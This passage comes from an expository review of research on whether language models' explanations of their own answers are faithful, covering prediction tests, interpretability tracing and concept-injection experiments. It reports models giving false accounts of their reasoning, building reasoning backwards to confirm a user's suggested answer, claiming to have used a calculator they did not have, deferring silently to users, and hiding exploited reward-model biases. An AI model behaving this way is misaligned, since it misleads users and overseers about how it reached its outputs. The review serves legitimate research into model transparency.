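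Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, even if a different model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues took the three best models in each family and replaced each of their explanations with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain from the model's own explanations | Normalised gain from another model's explanations |
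|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But most of the benefit does not depend on self-knowledge, since the outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers could predict most of what participants would report.

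The remaining advantage could have several sources. A model may draw on its own reasoning trace, which the outsider never saw, although the Gemma 3 models do not write such traces and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. A model might also state general beliefs that it uses whenever it answers, such as how much age matters in heart disease. Those beliefs would help a predictor even if the model had not observed how it reached this answer.

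In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It said the numbers were equal and it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma, which makes chance less likely.

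In the income task, explanations were no more misleading when the two people differed in race, sex or age, so there was no sign that models hid their use of these sensitive features. Explanations were more misleading when the people differed in education or occupation, perhaps because it is hard to say exactly how much these features count.

Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, and Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend. Among the proprietary models, size was not clearly linked to usefulness. Longer reasoning also made little difference.

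### People and models as predictors

People can use these explanations too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanations, and the explanations improved the predictions. They also raised the accuracy of two language models acting as predictors, by about 30 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one. These predictors could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from their being more willing to answer.

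Explanations written after the answer helped the language models slightly more than reasoning written before it. Although reasoning that comes first can influence the answer, it was not a better guide to the model's other answers.

A language model can do the predicting cheaply, but it may ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. The texts were chosen so that the model got half of them wrong. On several datasets, a predictor given only the task and the category names still agreed with the model on more than 70% of texts. A predictor that was always correct would have agreed on only 50%, so this one must have shared at least 40% of the model's mistakes.

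Adding explanations changed the predictions very little. In one comparison, one explanation linked the category "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, predictors did equally well with either explanation method.

Researchers can hide the category names to stop the predictor from solving the task, but an explanation can then succeed just by revealing those names. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the most successful explanation only revealed the original name and gave no information about how the model decided.

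The study by Mayne and colleagues partly guards against such shortcuts. Their predictors saw the model's original answer whether or not they saw its explanation, and the gain excludes whatever they could guess without the explanation. But a small gain could come from a poor explanation or from a predictor that ignored a good one.

### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

A model can also explain an answer by showing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this. Each model first classified a text, for instance by calling a film review positive. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its own answer. Finally, it classified the edited text, and the explanation passed if the answer changed.

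Larger models passed more often. After allowing for the task, the model family and the wording of the prompt, the researchers estimated that each doubling in size added 12 percentage points to the success rate. Their models ranged from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, or roughly six doublings, which would add more than 70 points. The trend can't continue at that rate for long because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

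A flip is weak evidence about why the model gave its first answer. Changing "wonderful" to "terrible" throughout a review would flip the answer of almost any competent model, regardless of which words led to its first answer. The larger models may simply be better at writing negative reviews. Requiring a small edit makes the test harder, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not check whether an even smaller edit would have flipped the answer.

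In one version, the model had to name the key evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. Its edits became smaller and fell more often on passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. Readers would probably have found these explanations more convincing, even though they were less reliable for predicting the model's behaviour.

### Good predictions can miss a cause

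An explanation can omit an influence, as cue tests often find, and still help predict a model's decisions, as prediction tests find. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, religion affected some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, but someone who read only about debts and income could still predict most of them. If none of the related applications in a prediction test differed in religion, omitting it from the explanation would not reduce the gain in prediction accuracy.

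An explanation can also predict well because it names something that usually accompanies the cause. If a model judge always picks the longer response but its stated reason is thoroughness, someone who predicts its choices from that reason will usually be right, because thorough responses tend to be long.

The choice of related questions therefore determines what a high gain means. A gain on ordinary questions shows that an explanation helps predict answers to such questions, but not that it names the feature that mattered.

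### Randomness and tests made for other explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. One problem is that both answers and explanations are partly random. If a model outputs yes to a question 60% of the time, a predictor given a perfect explanation still cannot be right more than 60% of the time.

To measure how much randomness in a model's answers limits prediction, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions repeatedly. They calculated the normalised gain of a predictor that always chose each model's most likely answer. It would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The explanations scored 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for only part of their shortfall from 100%.

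Mayne and colleagues reduced the effect of trivial wording changes by putting most of their records into fixed templates, in which only the words for the altered features differed. Researchers could measure the remaining effect by rewording questions without changing their meaning and counting how often the answer changes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to tests built for older methods, which explain an output by scoring each input word's importance. These tests delete the highest-scoring words and assume that each word contributes independently. But a self-explanation can describe a combination, for example that chest pain counts for more in an older patient. Deleting one word is a poor test of that statement, but a predictor can apply it to another patient. Mayne and colleagues let two features change at once partly to test such combinations.

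Herrewijnen and colleagues add that artificial inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit. This matters more for Kalyvas and colleagues' test, in which models classified text they had just written, than for a test that uses real records. Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections as a whole concern tests that alter the input, and their paper sets simulatability aside in a footnote.

### Which explanations people prefer

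Training self-explanations on people's preferences would probably reward plausibility, since people can't see how a model reached its output. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They also point out that a layperson may accept a medical explanation that a doctor would recognise as flawed.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what people prefer in step-by-step answers to reasoning questions. They took 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 80 reasoning questions from a standard test. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and the researchers also scored a sample. The researchers then trained a program to predict people's choices from the scores and calculated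 how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. The study defined plausibility as sounding believable "regardless of truth". Across eight analyses, covering two question sets and four kinds of scorer, faithfulness was among the five most influential qualities only once.

This fits the worry about training on preferences but doesn't establish it. A correct solution to a mathematics problem usually sounds right, so the analysis can't easily separate correctness from plausibility. The scorers also couldn't check answers against the model's actual computation, so they could base their faithfulness scores only on the text. The people who gave the preferences chose between answers from much older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1, and nobody asked them which answer best described a model's reasoning.

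None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training one copy of a model on the explanations people prefer and another on the explanations that best predict its behaviour, then comparing their normalised gains.

### Rewarding explanations that mention real influences

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to mention an influence only if it had affected their answer. They first recorded a model's answer to a question, then inserted a single word or an opinion, such as a teacher's view that the answer is A. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to help. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to "take credit", the explanation should mention it.

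The model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. It wrote 16 explanations of each answer, and training made the higher-reward ones more likely. Exactly half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would have averaged only 0.5.

Before training, there was almost no correlation between what influenced the models and what they mentioned. Afterwards, the correlations for inserted words were 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and those for opinions were 0.664 and 0.607. If errors were equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the explanation was right about the insertion in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for opinions need some caution because the paper prints the same two figures for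 a different kind of training, which may be a copying error.

That other training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to detect these influences when asked, but still left them out when they explained their answers in their own words.

The disclosure training carried over to two sets of questions the models had not trained on, with a correlation of up to 0.691. It carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to the other. After training only on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on inserted opinions, which by the same calculation is about 59% right. Qwen showed no transfer from words to opinions, and neither model showed any from opinions to words.

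The researchers recorded which insertions mattered before training and never updated the record. Training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations, so a trained model may have earned rewards for describing what its earlier version would have done. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Shorter explanations reduce false mentions but may leave out other information a reader needs.

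### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, directly rewarded reasoning traces for helping a predictor. They added a hint to a question, and the predictor used the model's trace to guess what the model would have answered without the hint. When a trace led to a wrong guess, the model rewrote it to state whether the hint had affected its answer, and the researchers trained the model on the successful rewrites.

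One question asked whether a woman had been wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving for himself. The user added that they thought she had not. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still agreed, but a reader could see that it was deferring to the user. It reasoned that most people would condemn her, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

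On one dataset, the predictor spotted only 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer before training. After training, it spotted 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The improvement extended to new hints, but barely to hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. On a 0 to 100 scale that combines detections and false alarms, the score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one.

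On more general questions, such as ones that ask about a different gas mixture or swap "most" and "least", training improved predictions by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from answers becoming easier to predict without the trace. A model can therefore score better by behaving more simply, without explaining itself any better. Training on hints also did not carry over to these general questions.

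In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a model's statements of policy. They asked Llama-3.1-8B how it handled a category of requests, such as those that encourage hatred, and rewarded descriptions that matched its responses. Training raised the normalised gain from −0.09 to 0.81, which means the descriptions went from slightly misleading the predictor to removing most of its errors. In another test, an outside model wrote requests that Llama would refuse if it followed its stated policy. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

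Without precautions, this training often produced the policy "be safe" for every category. Such a policy may be true, but a reader can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific conditions and used several model judges with different ethical outlooks, who tend to disagree about a vague policy.

They also tried the reverse, training the model to follow its stated policy. Attempts to make it produce harmful material then succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, but it also refused more harmless requests. This training resembles Strijbos and de Bruin's view of human reasons, in which stating a reason commits the speaker to act on it later. It can make the stated policy an accurate description of the model's later responses, but not of its earlier ones.

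### Can an outsider learn the same thing?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences on models' answers in ordinary conversations with users. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that took two numbers called "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Someone who explained the mistake by the misleading names could therefore have correctly predicted that renaming the numbers would make it rarer.

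The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and on planted hints, which had not been part of their training. After training, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversations and had no special training.

Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. A stronger predictor can already work out a lot from the conversation, so relying on a bad explanation lowers its accuracy more.

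Karvonen and colleagues then tested for privileged access by training two small models on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage over outsiders, but their outsiders knew only that the other model had given a particular answer. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the outsider learned from as many examples of the other model's behaviour as that model did. The advantage in the earlier comparison may therefore come from familiarity with the model's habits, which an outsider can acquire with enough examples, rather than from privileged access.

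## Evidence from inside brains and networks

Investigators use cue tests and prediction tests to infer from behaviour what caused a response. In a few cases, they also know part of the internal process that produced it, because a surgeon has cut a connection in a brain or because software can record every step of a network's computation. They can then check the explanation given for a single response, which they can't do by comparing groups.

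### A patient with a divided brain

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of where a person is looking, and mostly controls the opposite hand. After the operation, a picture flashed on the left reaches the right half but not the left half, which produces speech in most people.

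In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed a chicken claw to the right of a teenage patient known as P.S. and a snow scene to his left (*The Integrated Mind*, 1978). P.S. then picked the best matches from a set of pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Each hand had matched the picture received by the half of the brain that controls it. When they asked him why, P.S. said that he had seen a claw and picked the chicken, and "you have to clean out the chicken shed with a shovel".

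The speaking half of P.S.'s brain could see the shovel and the hand pointing at it, but it had not received the snow scene. Gazzaniga and LeDoux stress that he gave the chicken shed explanation as a fact, not as a guess. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of actions it did not start, and that healthy people have one too.

Researchers have tested only a small number of such patients in depth, and years of epilepsy may have changed their brains before the surgery. Researchers also disagree about what the operation divides. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared on either side, but could not compare pictures across the two sides. They concluded that the surgery had split perception but not consciousness. Others suspect that the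 remaining connections, or cues such as small movements, carry some information between the halves of the brain. This dispute is mostly about whether one person can have two minds. P.S.'s stated reason for choosing the shovel is false on either view, as long as the part of him that spoke did not know about the snow.

The case's implications for everyone else are less clear. An intact corpus callosum would have carried the snow scene to the other hemisphere, and P.S. might then have given the right reason. Like the swapped photographs, the experiment shows that people can fluently fill a gap in their knowledge, but in this case surgery had created the gap.

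### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the closest case in a language model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

A single neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of Claude that is easier to interpret. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls it a "replacement model". It has 30 million features, but only a few are active at a time. Many of the features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature affects later features and the answer. They drop the weak links, group features with similar meanings, and draw what remains as a graph.

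The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes a step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Claude answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

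When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a different process, as training adjusted the network to make better predictions. Nothing in that training made the explanation match the calculation.

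Claude's account is partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9. An intervention on another prompt supports this. The feature that adds them also helps Claude date journal citations, for example by predicting 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude's claim that it carried is false, but this would be harmless if Claude had taken "how did you get that?" as a request to show that 95 is correct, as Bortolotti's Swati might have done.

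The tracing is better evidence that Claude uses the two paths than that it does no carrying. An intervention can confirm that a path matters, but a step missing from the graph may lie in the part of Claude that the substitute fails to reproduce. The graph marks these gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. The substitute also copies Claude's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

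Research on other models also suggests that networks don't add the way schoolchildren do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices, much like turning the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers to add, and that also helps the model work out which month comes six months after August. These accounts differ from the one for Claude, but none involves carrying digits.

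### Reasoning built backwards from the user's answer

Claude explained the sum after answering it, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced cases in which it wrote its reasoning first. One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. In one version, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation either, so Claude was probably guessing.

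In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Claude had to multiply it by 5. According to the graph, Claude divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the start of the cosine's value. The written steps then arrived at 4, as if they had confirmed the user's answer.

When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's written steps led to the new one. On a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, Claude instead computed the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

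A cue test would also have detected the user's influence here, but it wouldn't have shown how that influence worked. Claude worked backward from the user's suggested answer to a value for the cosine, though its written steps start with the cosine. The trace presents 0.8 as the value of a cosine that Claude never calculated, so it is false as well as incomplete, and Zaman and Srivastava's defence of explanations that omit a hint doesn't cover it. However, the researchers chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, and the graph doesn't show why Claude used the suggestion.

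Tracing can also reveal an influence that a model has learned to hide. Another team had trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and penalised it for mentioning those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of their test dialogues. Suppressing the related features cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model's failure to mention the biases resembles lying more than confabulation, but its answers alone might not reveal the difference.

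### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Models may sometimes have privileged access to what they compute, even though one gave a false account of how it did a sum. Comparisons between models and outside observers have given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Binder and colleagues' finding that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But in another comparison, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

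In another experiment, a model correctly reported its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) attributes this success to surface clues in the text that anyone could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

In a more direct test, Lindsey used the technique behind the forced-word experiment to see whether models notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their networks, added the activation pattern for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" on some trials, and asked whether they detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. A model that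 mentioned the word first could have noticed the concept by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the layer and strength that Lindsey chose because they worked best. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." But lucky guessing can't explain the successes, because none of the released models gave a false positive in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias towards agreeing.

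Even successful answers may be partly confabulated. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly linked it to loudness or shouting, but also called it "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. The experiment can verify that the model detected the injection and identified the concept, but not that it accurately described what the injection was like.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

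Noticing that something is unusual may not require knowing what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether two large open models could detect and name injected concepts, using 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers but correctly named the concept in only 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong answer. These wrong guesses had no clear connection to the injected concepts, though a connection would be expected if the models had partly recognised them.

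Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real signal that something has happened is paired with an invented account of what it was. A tendency to agree explains some, but not all, of Qwen's reports of injected thoughts. At one effective setting, Qwen also said yes in 29% of coherent trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, but it said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts.

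*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions what these models are detecting. It also re-examines two earlier kinds of experiment in which researchers grouped examples by a model's internal states and asked the model to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers using only the input did as well as the model or better, so its correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seemed that it can read its own states. In one test, Llama 3 70B had to judge how strongly its stored knowledge had held up against a contradictory claim. It chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names of two things involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

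That criticism doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, because the text stays the same while the activations change. For that design, Singh and colleagues added trials with a misleading prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to keep bringing it up, without directly altering its activations. Four of the five open models they tested often reported these trials as injected thoughts, and the fifth almost never reported an injection of any kind. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials with misleading prompts, but in only 10.9% of the trials with real injections.

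Those models had no option to name the prompt as the cause. When the researchers added this option, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from the effect of the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40% of real injections to tampering and 38% to the prompt.

This is good evidence that we can't use such reports to detect tampering. It is weaker evidence that the models have no access to their own states, because someone can know that they feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or drink. Singh and colleagues accept that real self-monitoring might not identify where a disturbance came from. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that the models lack it. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

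### What produces the reports

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B detects an injection in two stages. Some features normally promote the answer "no". An injection activates earlier features that suppress them, which allows the model to say "yes". Naming the concept relies mostly on separate, later parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without correctly naming the concept.

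Macar and colleagues also compared versions of the model.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before it learned to act as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Released assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Released assistant, with a pattern linked to refusing requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model answered yes about equally often with or without an injection, so its answers didn't show whether one had occurred. OLMo, a model with public versions from each stage of training, could first tell the trials apart after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training it only to imitate the better responses didn't produce this ability. The last row of the table suggests that the released assistant often denies an injection it could have reported, perhaps because it has learned to deny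 having thoughts. A model can therefore detect more injections than it reports, much as some people noticed a swapped photograph but said nothing.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the task that was easier to score. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three small models to name the place or answer "none". The models found the right place in 44 to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten places, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best. They also found one set of components that affected whether a model reported a change and another that affected which place it reported. When they redirected the second set to a different place, the models tended to report that place instead.

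Zou and colleagues therefore argue that detecting an anomaly inside oneself counts as introspection if the report depends on that anomaly and the text gives no clue to it. Such detection does not meet the stricter standard that Singh and colleagues set.

The signal from an injected pattern may also be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from activations at the end of the prompt. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Early in the model's training, the classifier reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of the base model's training, those answers were right 89.6% of the time.

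So an injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network almost by itself, and a model can learn to report it without any wider ability to examine its own computation. Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as their classifier, and they don't rule out introspection. But the cause of an ordinary answer may not leave a trace that is as easy to detect, so a model that detects a pattern for "dust" injected at four times its normal strength could still misreport how it adds numbers.

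### People and models compared

P.S. and Claude both gave an explanation that most listeners would accept, since people do clean chicken sheds with shovels and carry the one when they add. Nisbett and Wilson's theory of shared ideas about causes predicts such answers from people.

People who say "I carried the one" are usually right, because they consciously followed that rule. Claude, however, learned the explanation from such people, so its fluency is little evidence of how it reached its own answer. Preference training may then reward plausible explanations over faithful ones. People also want to sound reasonable, but nobody has adjusted their brains over millions of examples to produce the explanations that readers expect.

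The two cases also differ in what information the speaker had. The half of P.S.'s brain that spoke had never received the snow scene, so practice could not have helped him report what the other half saw. When Claude explained its sum, it could still draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, and the forced-word experiment suggests that models sometimes do so. Better training might therefore make a model's accounts more accurate, as it did for reports of fine-tuned weights.

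Models are also much easier to study than brains. Researchers can repeat a prompt as often as they like, and they can change one feature inside the model and then change it back, whereas a surgeon can't reconnect a brain to see whether the explanation improves. Singh and colleagues point out that a model's computations are fully observable, while psychologists usually have to infer mental processes from behaviour. But researchers still have to interpret the recorded numbers. When tracing works, a trained person usually needs an hour or two to understand the graph for one answer, and longer to test it, so nobody can yet check explanations this way as fast as models write them.
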